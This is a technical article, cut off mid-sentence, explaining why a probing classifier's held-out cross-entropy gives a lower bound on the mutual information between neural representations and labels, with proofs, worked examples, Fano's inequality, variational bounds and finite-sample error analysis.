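# Probe cross-entropy as a lower bound on mutual information

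## What a probe is and the information quantities used to read it

A probe, or probing classifier, is a classifier trained to predict a label from the internal activations of a neural network. The network has usually learned some other task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and was not trained directly on the label, which might be a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is grammatical. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, the activations carry information about it. Mutual information measures how much information the activations carry about the label. The uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, minus the probe's expected loss on new data, is a lower bound on the mutual information.

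In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word). Studies of translation models, sentence encoders and vision networks soon followed. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave the fullest statement of the information-theoretic reading in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, where they proposed that probing a network is the same as estimating a mutual information.

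### Building a probe

The usual test case is part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. Often the word alone determines the tag, but not always. The word *blind* is an adjective in "love is blind", a sentence that Pimentel and colleagues use, and a verb in "greed can blind love". A vector that depended only on the word would be the same in both sentences, so it could not be used to distinguish the adjective from the verb.

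To build a probe, a researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs labelled sentences through it, and records each word's vector of activations at a chosen layer. This vector is the representation, R, and the word's tag is the label, Y. Language models often split a word into several pieces, each with its own vector, and a common fix is to average these vectors. The researcher then trains the probe on the recorded vectors and tags, without using the network again.

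A probe is trained on vectors from a frozen network, whereas training an ordinary tagger changes the network itself. *Neural POS Tagging for the Low-Resource Saraiki* (2026) describes an ordinary tagger for Saraiki, a language of Pakistan. The score of such a tagger depends on what the network can learn with more training, while a probe can use only the vectors as they already are.

The simplest probes are linear. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train one on Pythia, a family of open language models, using English web text with hand-made grammatical annotation. Their probe has the form

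q(y|r) = softmax(W(r − r̄) + b)

Here r̄ is the mean of the training vectors, W holds one row of weights for each tag, and b holds one constant for each tag. The softmax function exponentiates the resulting scores and divides each by their total, so that they are positive and sum to one. The larger model in the study, Pythia-1B, has 2,048 activations per token at each layer, so with 16 tags the probe has 32,768 weights and 16 constants. Training makes ten passes over the data and lowers the average of −log q(y|r), the penalty for giving the correct tag a low probability. Other researchers use probes with hidden layers, which can draw curved boundaries between tags. Both kinds of probe output a probability for every tag rather than a single best guess, and everything below depends on having those probabilities.

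With tens of thousands of adjustable weights, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore divide the labelled examples into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights and the development set (or validation set) to choose any settings that the fitting leaves open. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the development set to choose the strength of a penalty on large weights. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues train 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and other settings, and keep the one with the best validation score. The test set is used only to score the chosen probe. The development set can't also be used for this, because the best of 50 probes on a given set of examples owes its score there partly to chance.

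The proportions of training, development and test data vary. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports a 70/15/15 split. For English part-of-speech tagging, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used about 177,000 tokens for training, 22,000 for development and 22,000 for testing.

### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

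A toy example can illustrate all the quantities. Suppose half the words in a corpus are nouns, a quarter are verbs and a quarter are adjectives. Suppose a network produces only two vectors, *a* for every noun and *b* for every verb or adjective.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the representation. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as

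H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

with the sum running over the labels. Each label contributes its surprise, −log p(y), weighted by how often it occurs. With logarithms to base 2, a noun has a surprise of 1 and a verb or an adjective has a surprise of 2, so the label entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. Entropy is zero when one label is certain. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of labels, when all labels are equally likely.

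The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Base e gives nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the toy label entropy can also be written as 1.04 nats. Most machine-learning software computes losses with natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Reading bits as nats overstates a quantity by 44 percent, and reading nats as bits understates it by 31 percent.

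**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the representation is known:

H(Y|R) = Σ p(r) H(Y|R = r)

Vector *a* leaves no uncertainty, since the word must be a noun. Vector *b* leaves 1 bit, since verb and adjective are equally likely. Each vector occurs half the time, so the conditional entropy, which is the average over the vectors, is 0.5 bits. Shannon showed that this average never exceeds the label entropy, although a particular value of r can leave an observer less certain than before.

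**Mutual information** is the difference between the two:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

In the toy case it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Here that question is "Is this word a noun?"

Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information depend only on the true distribution p, not on any probe. The remaining two quantities compare p with the probabilities q that a probe assigns. Suppose the probe matches p exactly for *a*, but for *b* it gives half its probability to "noun", a tag that never occurs with *b*.

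| Vector | Share of words | True p(y\|r) | Probe's q(y\|r) | Entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | ½ | noun 1 | noun 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | ½ | verb ½, adjective ½ | noun ½, verb ¼, adjective ¼ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

**KL divergence** (for Kullback and Leibler), or relative entropy, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones at a given vector:

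D(p‖q) = Σ p(y|r) log [p(y|r) / q(y|r)]

At *b* the probe gives each outcome that can occur half its true probability. The base-2 logarithm of the true probability divided by the probe's is 1 for each of these outcomes, so the divergence is 1 bit. Weissman (2024) proves in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and p are equal.

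**Cross-entropy** is the average surprise of someone who believes q while the labels come from p:

−Σ p(y|r) log q(y|r)

At *b*, the cross-entropy is 2 bits. Cross-entropy always equals the entropy, which is the actual uncertainty in the label, plus the KL divergence, which is the excess due to the probe's wrong probabilities. Here each is 1 bit. Averaged over both vectors, the toy probe's cross-entropy is 1 bit. Subtracting this from the label entropy of 1.5 bits gives 0.5 bits, half of the true mutual information.

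Nobody knows p for real data, so researchers replace the average over p by an average over n test examples:

−(1/n) Σ log q(yᵢ|rᵢ)

The held-out cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag of each test word. If that probability is 0.99, the loss for the word is 0.014 bits, and if it is 0.51, the loss is 0.97 bits. Accuracy, the share of words for which the top guess is right, does not distinguish the two cases.

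### Why researchers want a figure in bits

Most probing papers report accuracy, but the score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines an experiment that yields 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. It would be impressive with forty labels of roughly equal frequency, but if 85 percent of the examples carry the same label, a classifier can score 85 by ignoring the representation and always guessing that label. Researchers therefore compare the probe's accuracy with a majority-label baseline, a probe on a randomly initialised network, human performance, or the best published system.

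The mutual information between label and representation is zero exactly when the two are independent, meaning the vector doesn't help in guessing the tag. It can't exceed the label entropy, which is all the uncertainty there is to remove. Pimentel and colleagues put this ceiling at 3.61 bits for English part-of-speech tags, compared with the 4 bits that 16 equally common tags would give. The ceiling is often known before any experiment. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark study of mutual information estimators, gives the example of 4,000 image classes, for which no representation can carry more than 8.3 nats (about 12 bits) about the class.

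Mutual information also does not depend on how the network encodes its information. Multiplying every activation by ten, rotating the whole space, or cubing each coordinate changes the vectors, but each change can be undone, so no information is lost. Czyż and colleagues prove more generally that continuous one-to-one transformations of either variable leave the mutual information unchanged. This matters when comparing two layers, or two networks, whose activations share neither scale nor arrangement. A linear probe's accuracy can change under such transformations, since cubing the coordinates can bend a straight boundary between nouns and verbs into one that no linear probe can draw.

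The true mutual information is invariant under these transformations, but Czyż and colleagues found that estimates from finite samples do change, even when the samples are large. So whether a figure in bits is as neutral as it is reputed to be depends on the method used to estimate it.

### Why counting does not work

The label entropy is easy to estimate. With 16 tags and tens of thousands of words, one can count how often each tag occurs and put the observed frequencies into Shannon's formula. The conditional entropy is harder because it requires p(y|r), the true probability of each tag given each vector. In the toy case, with only two vectors, one could still estimate this by counting, for example, how many of the words with vector *b* are verbs.

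In real representations, two words almost never have the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that if a standard left-to-right language model starts with random weights, then after any finite number of training steps, two different input texts give different final vectors with probability one. They also checked 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no exceptions. The vector at a word depends on that word and everything before it, so it recurs only when all of that text recurs. This happens at the first word of a sentence, since many begin with "The", but rarely by the tenth. A vector that occurs once has only one tag, which isn't enough to tell whether that tag's true probability was 0.99 or 0.6.

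An obvious remedy is to divide the space into cells and count within each cell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, did this for a small network by sorting each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals. Unusually, their network had only 4,096 possible inputs, so they could go through all of them. With natural text, the number of cells quickly becomes too large. Splitting each of 18 coordinates into just "high" and "low" makes 262,144 cells, more than the 177,000 training tokens in the English data of Zhu and Rudzicz. A modest language encoder has 768 coordinates, and the same split makes a number of cells that is 232 digits long.

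It can also be hard to see from the count that it has failed. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, gives an example with 512 data points in four equally common classes, so the label entropy is 2 bits. If the cells are too large, nearly all the points fall into one of them and the estimated mutual information is close to zero. If the cells are too small, nearly every point has a cell to itself. Each occupied cell then contains a single label, so the estimated conditional entropy is zero and the estimated mutual information is the full 2 bits. The estimate would still be 2 bits if someone had shuffled the labels at random and removed any connection between label and vector.

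Accurately estimating mutual information can take an impractical number of samples when the variables have many dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) consider two continuous variables with K coordinates in total across both. They argue that if each coordinate has a range of A and the finest detail in the joint distribution has a width of a, an accurate estimate takes far more than (A/a)^K samples. If A/a is 10 and K is 10, that means far more than ten billion samples. They also see traditional methods fail at roughly ten coordinates in total, and Czyż and colleagues found histogram methods unusable from four.

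A probe avoids this problem by using the same weights for every vector. It learns them from one set of words, and they give tag probabilities for any vector, including new ones. Its cross-entropy on the test words is an average that does not require any vector to occur twice. But the probabilities it uses are the probe's own q, not the true p.

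## Why held-out cross-entropy gives a lower bound on mutual information

A probe's probabilities are almost never exactly right, and wrong probabilities can only raise the probe's expected cross-entropy. The label entropy minus this cross-entropy is therefore almost always less than the mutual information, and never more.

### The proof

Take any probe q and hold it fixed. Its expected cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y|r) over label–vector pairs from the true distribution p. For each pair,

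−log q(y|r) = −log p(y|r) + log [p(y|r) / q(y|r)]

since the log p(y|r) terms on the right cancel. Now average both sides over p. The average of −log p(y|r) is the conditional entropy, H(Y|R), by definition. The average of the log ratio over the labels at a given r is the KL divergence at that r, which then has to be averaged over r. So

expected cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + E_r[D(p(·|r)‖q(·|r))]

where E_r means the average over vectors.

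It remains to show that the divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm satisfies ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio q/p at any r gives, in nats,

−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

where the sums run over the labels that can occur at r. Their true probabilities sum to one, and the probe's probabilities for them sum to at most one. Subtracting the expected cross-entropy from the label entropy therefore gives

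H(Y) − expected cross-entropy = I(Y;R) − E_r[D(p(·|r)‖q(·|r))] ≤ I(Y;R)

The left side is the cross-entropy bound, and the average divergence is the gap between it and the mutual information. The gap is zero only if the probe's probabilities match the true ones at every vector that occurs. The proof requires only that the probe's outputs are probabilities, so the bound holds whether the probe is linear or deep, and whether or not it was trained well.

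Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, introduced this bound to design encoders that send as much information as possible through a noisy channel. The mutual information was usually too hard to compute, so they replaced the unknown distribution of the source given the received signal with a decoder q that they chose, and maximised the resulting lower bound. The bound is called variational because one searches over q to make it as tight as possible. Their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder and improving the decoder, holding the other fixed each time. In probing, the frozen network is the encoder and the probe is the decoder, so only the decoder step remains.

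One of Barber and Agakov's examples is a mobile-phone base station that receives the sum of several users' signals plus noise. Each user sends one random bit, so the source entropy in bits is exactly the number of users. They used the bound to compare ways of decoding the bits, and in a few trials it was negative. The proof allows this because the gap between the bound and the mutual information can be larger than the mutual information itself.

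Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to probing in 2020, treating a word's tag as the source and the network's vector as the received signal. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) credit the connection between probe training and mutual information to Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis.

If the inputs and labels are fixed, their mutual information is fixed too, and training a classifier can raise only the lower bound, by shrinking the gap between the bound and the mutual information. People often describe this connection more loosely. For example, *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy* (Qin, Kim and Gedeon, 2019) states that training a classifier with cross-entropy maximises the mutual information between inputs and labels.

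The same point applies to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, observe that the usual training loss for these models is the cross-entropy of a two-way classifier. Lowering it therefore raises a lower bound on the information that the prompt and answers carry about the preference. Their formula adds the entropy of the whole data distribution, whereas the proof requires the entropy of the preference label alone, which is at most 1 bit. This doesn't affect training, because the entropy is a constant, but it matters a great deal when estimating the information in bits.

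### A worked example

Suppose the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the representation R takes two equally likely values. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 given one value of R and 0.1 given the other. Y has the same entropy in both cases, so the conditional entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

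Four probes each predict the more likely label for both values of R, but they assign it different probabilities.

| Probability given to the likelier label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Gap (bits) | Cross-entropy bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.522 | 0.053 | 0.478 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.998 | 0.529 | 0.002 |

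The probe that assigns 0.9 to the likelier label is perfect, and its bound equals the mutual information. The probe that assigns 0.8 is underconfident, and its bound is about a tenth lower. Overconfidence lowers the bound much more. A probe that assigns 0.99 has a loss of only 0.014 bits when the likelier label occurs, but 6.64 bits when it doesn't, which is one time in ten. At 0.999 the loss on each miss is 9.97 bits, and the bound is almost zero even though the probe still distinguishes the two values of R perfectly. At 0.9999 the bound is −0.33 bits, which is correct but useless, since mutual information is never negative. Rescaling an overconfident probe's probabilities can often recover much of the loss, as a later section explains.

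So a low bound is not evidence that the representation carries little information. From the 0.999 probe alone, we would know only that the mutual information lies between 0.002 bits and the label entropy of 1 bit. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes another upper bound, but using it here would require a formula for the probability of each vector given the label, which nobody has for a language model's activations on natural text.

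Comparing two representations has a similar problem. Poole and colleagues point out that the entropy term is the same for any two representations of the same label, so one can compare them without knowing it. But the gap between the bound and the true mutual information can differ between representations. If two representations each carried 0.531 bits, the one with the 0.8 probe would appear to carry 0.155 bits more than the one with the 0.99 probe. Pimentel and colleagues note that the error in such a comparison is the difference between two average KL divergences. This error can have either sign, so the difference between the two bounds is not a lower bound on the difference in mutual information.

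### Expected loss, test loss and training loss

The inequality holds exactly for a fixed probe's expected loss, which is its average loss over the true distribution. The average loss on a test set drawn from that distribution is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, as long as nobody used the test examples to train or choose the probe. But a single test average can be too low by chance, and the estimated bound can then be higher than the true mutual information.

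In the coin example, suppose a researcher tests the perfect probe on ten examples. Its loss is 0.152 bits when the likelier label occurs and 3.32 bits when the other one does. There is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten examples have the likelier label. The average loss is then 0.152 bits and the estimated bound is 0.848 bits, well above the true 0.531. If exactly one example has the unlikely label, the estimate is correct, and if two do, it falls to 0.214 bits. A larger test set makes a serious overshoot less likely but doesn't rule it out. The next section works out how large the error can be, including the error from estimating the label entropy.

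The training loss isn't right even on average, because it is computed on the same examples the probe was fitted to. Suppose the researcher *trains* on ten examples, and all of them happen to have the likelier label. A probe that matches the observed frequencies gives that label a probability of 1. Its training loss is zero, and subtracting this from the label entropy gives an estimate of 1 bit, nearly twice the true mutual information. On new data, one label in ten is the other label, to which the probe gives a probability of 0, so its expected cross-entropy is infinite.

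This isn't limited to small samples. Suppose the probe family includes the true conditional distribution, and training finds the member of the family with the lowest training loss. That loss can't be higher than the loss of the true distribution on the same examples, which averages to H(Y|R) over many training sets. So the training loss is on average at or below H(Y|R), and the label entropy minus the training loss is on average at or above the mutual information, whereas a lower bound must be at or below it. If the family doesn't include the true distribution, its best member has a higher expected loss than H(Y|R), but fitting still lowers the training loss, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

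Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* that an image classifier with an extremely small training loss has learned to treat the conditional entropy of the label given the image as zero. Some images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are ambiguous, such as a 4 that looks like a 9. But each image has only one label, so the classifier lowers its training loss by putting all its probability on that label.

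The bound also applies only to the distribution the test data came from. Suppose that in a second corpus the coin's label is independent of R. The probe that outputs 0.9 then has a cross-entropy of 1.74 bits, which gives a bound of −0.74 bits. This bound is valid for the second corpus, where the mutual information is zero, but it does not affect the 0.531 bits in the first.

Mixing two distributions is more dangerous, because it can produce a figure that is too high. Suppose a researcher computes a label entropy of 1 bit on a balanced corpus, then tests on one where 99 percent of the labels are 1. A probe that ignores the representation and always gives label 1 a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.08 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit gives 0.92 bits of apparent information, even though the probe used nothing from the representation. The label entropy of the test corpus is also 0.08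 bits, so using it correctly gives a bound of zero.

### Accuracy compared with cross-entropy

All four probes in the table are 90 percent accurate, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a perfect probe from one whose cross-entropy bound is almost zero. However, accuracy also gives a lower bound on mutual information, and in this example that bound is tighter than the cross-entropy bound from the overconfident probes.

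This bound comes from Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving impossibility results, and arguably still the most versatile. As *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) presents it, the inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate when someone has to choose between several hypotheses. If the data carry little information about which hypothesis is true, errors are unavoidable. One can also read it in reverse: if errors are rare, the data must carry a lot of information. With C possible labels and an error probability of e,

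I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log(C − 1)

where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The inequality assumes that the guess is based on R alone, and that e is the true error probability rather than the share of errors in one test set.

Fano's inequality follows from applying the cross-entropy bound to a cruder probe that keeps only the original probe's top guesses. The cruder probe gives each top guess a probability of 1 − e, where e is the original probe's error rate, and splits the remaining e equally among the other C − 1 labels. Its loss is −log(1 − e) when the guess is right and −log[e/(C − 1)] when it is wrong. The average loss is h(e) + e log(C − 1), and subtracting this from the label entropy gives Fano's bound.

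In the coin example, C is 2, so the last term is zero and Fano's bound is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for all four probes. The cruder probe built from the overconfident one is identical to the perfect probe because every example is equally uncertain, so a single error rate describes them all.

A different representation might determine the label 80 percent of the time and leave both labels equally likely the other 20 percent. The best possible accuracy is again 90 percent, because guessing is right in half of the doubtful cases, so Fano's bound is still 0.531 bits. But the conditional entropy, which a perfect probe's cross-entropy would equal, is only 0.2 bits, so the mutual information is 0.8 bits. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the probe can tell which cases are doubtful, so a representation can have lower accuracy and still carry more information. If this one determined the label only 76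 percent of the time, the best accuracy would fall to 88 percent and the mutual information to 0.76 bits, which is still more than the original representation carries.

Fano's bound is looser when there are many labels. As Yi and colleagues explain, its log(C − 1) term treats all the wrong labels as equally likely whenever the guess is wrong. Suppose a probe for English part-of-speech tags is 95 percent accurate, with 16 tags and a label entropy of 3.61 bits, the figure Pimentel and colleagues report. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of 3.13 bits on the mutual information. If only one other tag were possible whenever the guess was wrong, the log(C − 1) term would be zero and the bound would rise to 3.32 bits.

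Choi and colleagues also relate accuracy to information, but their result is about the probe's estimate and not about the true mutual information. Their Theorem 2 assumes C labels and a probe that never gives the true label a probability below some positive number ε. If the probe's accuracy is a, the theorem puts the cross-entropy bound between these limits:

H(Y) − a log C + (1 − a) log ε < cross-entropy bound < H(Y) − (1 − a) log 2

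The proof has two cases. If the top guess is right, the true label has the largest of the C probabilities, so its probability is at least 1/C. If the top guess is wrong, another label has a larger probability, so the true label's probability is less than ½. The theorem follows from these bounds and the assumption about ε.

For the 0.999 probe, ε is 0.001 and the limits are −0.90 and 0.90 bits. The actual bound is 0.002 bits, so we learn very little about it from the accuracy. Choi and colleagues call the relation quite loose in theory. The upper limit also doesn't apply to the true mutual information. If the label is a fair coin flip and the probe guesses at random, its accuracy is ½ and the upper limit on its estimate is 0.5 bits, but the representation might determine the label completely and carry 1 bit.

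Accuracy and cross-entropy can also rank probes differently on real networks. Choi and colleagues classified spoken words from the layers of XLS-R, a speech model with 300 million parameters. They compared a linear probe with fine-tuning, where they trained all the layers after the one under study, in effect using them as a larger probe. Fine-tuning always gave the higher information estimate, and therefore the tighter bound, but in the earlier layers its accuracy was slightly lower than the linear probe's.

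### Other variational bounds

The cross-entropy bound requires the label entropy and a probe whose probabilities sum to one. Both are easy to obtain with 16 tags. They are much harder to obtain when predicting images or videos, because nobody knows the entropy of natural images, and it is difficult to build a model that assigns them normalised probabilities. Researchers working on such problems often use bounds that require neither.

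These bounds use a critic, a function f(y,r) that gives each pair of label y and vector r a score, which can be any number and need not be a probability. The critic scores real pairs, in which the label belongs to the vector, and shuffled pairs, in which the label comes from another example. Shuffling removes any dependence between label and vector, so the better the scores separate real pairs from shuffled ones, the more information the vectors must contain about the labels.

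Write E_real and E_shuffled for averages over the two kinds of pairs. In nats, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is

I(Y;R) ≥ E_real[f] − log E_shuffled[exp(f)]

and the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is

I(Y;R) ≥ E_real[f] − E_shuffled[exp(f)] / e

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. InfoNCE, which comes from work on learning representations without labels, uses a batch of K real pairs and compares each vector's own label with all the labels in the batch:

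I(Y;R) ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log (exp f(yᵢ,rᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(yⱼ,rᵢ)))]

Poole and colleagues show that all three come from the bound of Barber and Agakov. The idea is to turn the critic into a probe by setting

q(y|r) = p(y) exp f(y,r) / Z(r)

where Z(r) is the average of exp f(y,r) over labels drawn from p(y), and makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this q into the cross-entropy bound produces a term that cancels the label entropy and leaves

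I(Y;R) ≥ E_real[f] − E_r[log Z(r)]

This explains why a critic doesn't need the label entropy, but the formula still contains log Z(r), which is hard to compute when there are too many possible labels to sum over. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so replacing E_r[log Z(r)] with log E_r[Z(r)] cannot raise the bound. The result is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The NWJ bound follows from the inequality log x ≤ x/e. The InfoNCE derivation is longer, but it replaces Z(r) with the average over the batch.

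With exact averages and the same scores, the bound from a normalised classifier is at least as high as Donsker–Varadhan's, which is at least as high as NWJ's. The flexibility of critics has other drawbacks too. Donsker–Varadhan contains the logarithm of an average, and Poole and colleagues warn that using a sample average there biases the estimate, so that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. NWJ doesn't have this bias, but its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. InfoNCE is steadier, but it can never exceed log K. A later section discusses this ceiling and the limits on the other bounds. A probe's test loss is a plain average of logarithms, so with a known label entropy, its bound has neither the bias nor the log K ceiling.

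### How a softmax classifier connects them

An ordinary classifier probe gives each label a score s(y,r) before the softmax, and these scores define a critic f(y,r) = s(y,r) − log p(y). Substituting this critic into the formula for q cancels the factor p(y), so q is the softmax of the scores and Z(r) is the sum of exp s(y,r) over the labels. With 16 tags, this sum has 16 terms, so it doesn't need to be approximated with shuffled pairs.

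Conversely, any normalised probe q(y|r) gives a critic f = log[q(y|r)/p(y)]. The average of exp(f) over shuffled pairs is then exactly 1, so its logarithm is zero and the Donsker–Varadhan bound equals the cross-entropy bound. The NWJ bound also equals the cross-entropy bound if the critic is f + 1.

In their version of this argument, Qin and colleagues use the scores themselves as the critic. If all M labels are equally common, the bound is log M minus the cross-entropy, which is correct because log M is then the label entropy. Choi and colleagues go further and treat softmax cross-entropy training as identical to InfoNCE. The two objectives differ only by a constant when every label occurs equally often in the batch, but otherwise the InfoNCE denominator gives common labels more weight.

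When some labels are more common than others, Qin and colleagues propose a "probability-corrected" softmax, which weights each term in the denominator by how common the label is. They tested it on simulated data with five overlapping clusters of points, the largest five times as big as the smallest. With one-dimensional points, the true mutual information was about 1.02 nats. The corrected softmax gave 0.96, but the ordinary softmax overestimated it at 1.11. With two-dimensional points, the ordinary softmax was again too high, giving 1.31 when the true value was 1.23.

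An ordinary softmax classifier can't violate the bound in expectation, so the error probably comes from the constant used for the label entropy. Five equally common labels have an entropy of log M = 1.61 nats, but the unequal frequencies in this experiment reduce it to 1.49. If the estimate used log M, it was too high by 0.12 nats. Subtracting this gives 0.99 and 1.19, both below the true values. The softmax can handle unequal labels because the constants it adds to the scores can absorb the label frequencies. The fix is to subtract the cross-entropy from the actual label entropy rather than from log M.

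## Errors from finite data: bias, variance and confidence intervals

The proof of the cross-entropy bound uses the true label entropy and the probe's expected cross-entropy. In practice, researchers estimate the first from label counts and the second from the trained probe's average loss on a test set. The published figure is the estimated label entropy, Ĥ(Y), minus this average loss. Training the probe on limited data makes the figure too low, which still leaves a valid lower bound. Chance variation in the test set can make the figure too high, and it may then exceed the mutual information.

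### Four sources of error

Write L(q) for the expected cross-entropy of a probe q, and L̂(q) for its average loss on the test set. Let q̂ be the trained probe and q* the member of the probe family with the lowest expected cross-entropy. The estimate is Ĥ(Y) − L̂(q̂), and

I(Y;R) − estimate = [L(q*) − H(Y|R)] + [L(q̂) − L(q*)] + [L̂(q̂) − L(q̂)] + [H(Y) − Ĥ(Y)]

since the terms in L(q*) and L(q̂) cancel. Each bracket is a separate error.

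| Error | Effect on the estimate | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation, L(q*) − H(Y\|R) | never raises it | a richer probe family |
| Estimation, L(q̂) − L(q*) | never raises it | more training data, or a smaller family |
| Test sampling, L̂(q̂) − L(q̂) | either way, zero on average | more test data |
| Label entropy, H(Y) − Ĥ(Y) | either way, but lowers it on average | more labels to count |

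The approximation and estimation errors add up to the gap between the bound and the mutual information. No formula gives the approximation error, because it depends on the unknown H(Y|R). The other three have useful approximations.

### What limited training data cost

A probe family is well-specified if it contains the true conditional distribution. The approximation error is then zero, and the gap comes only from the trained weights differing by chance from the best ones.

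Near the best weights θ*, the expected loss has the shape of a bowl:

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ*)

where J is a matrix that measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, they scatter around θ* with covariance J⁻¹/n, where n is the number of training examples. So the data pin the weights down best in exactly the directions where an error would cost the most. The two effects cancel, and every free parameter costs 1/(2n) nats on average. With d parameters, the expected estimation error is about

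d/(2n) nats

*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) gives the classical result that, as n grows with d fixed, 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so for a probe with thousands of parameters, the estimation error hardly varies, relative to its mean, from one training set to another.

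The training loss has the same curvature, but its minimum is at θ̂ instead of θ*, so it is lower at θ̂ than at θ* by about d/(2n). At θ*, the training loss equals the expected test loss on average, because θ* doesn't depend on the training data. At θ̂, the training loss is therefore about d/(2n) below that value on average, and the expected test loss is about d/(2n) above it, so the two differ by about d/n.

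A linear probe for 16 tags on a representation with 768 coordinates has 16 × 769 = 12,304 weights and constants. Adding the same amount to all 16 scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so one tag's weights and constant are redundant, which leaves 15 × 769 = 11,535 free parameters. With 72,869 training words, the number in the Basque data of Pimentel and colleagues, the expected estimation error is 11,535/(2 × 72,869) = 0.079 nats, or 0.114 bits. (It is 0.107 bits for the 15 tags that the Basque data use.) The standard deviation across training sets is only about 0.0015 bits.

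A loss of 0.11 bits is small compared with the Basque label entropy of 3.17 bits, but large compared with the conditional entropy. The probe that Pimentel and colleagues selected for Basque vectors from BERT, a widely used language encoder, had a test cross-entropy of 0.36 bits. With the 203,762 training words they had for English, the linear probe's expected estimation error would fall to 0.04 bits.

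### When the formula fails

The derivation assumes many examples per parameter. The Marathi data of Pimentel and colleagues have 2,997 training words and 15 tags, so a linear probe on 768 coordinates would have 10,766 free parameters, more than three per word. The formula's result of 2.6 bits is meaningless here, because a probe this large can usually fit its training labels perfectly.

Suppose there are two labels and some flat boundary puts every training example on the correct side. Doubling all the weights keeps the boundary where it is but moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so the training loss falls. Each further doubling lowers it again, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. As the weights grow, the loss on a new example on the wrong side of the boundary grows without limit. Chardon and colleagues explain that logistic regression (the two-label linear probe)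 has a finite solution only if no such boundary exists.

Whether a hyperplane can perfectly separate the training examples by label depends on the ratio of the representation's dimension d to the number of examples n, and on the strength of the signal. For labels chosen by coin flips, Cover showed in 1965 that separation goes from almost certain to almost impossible at about two examples per parameter when d is large. Candès and Sur later proved that for Gaussian representations the change is equally sharp when the labels depend on the representation, and that a stronger dependence requires more examples to prevent separation. An unregularised linear probe therefore most easily becomes overconfident on representations that nearly determine the label, which are the kind researchers most hope to find.

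A second assumption was that the family contains the true distribution. No one expects the log-probabilities of English tags to be exactly linear in a language model's activations. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, give the corrected formula, d_eff/(2n), with

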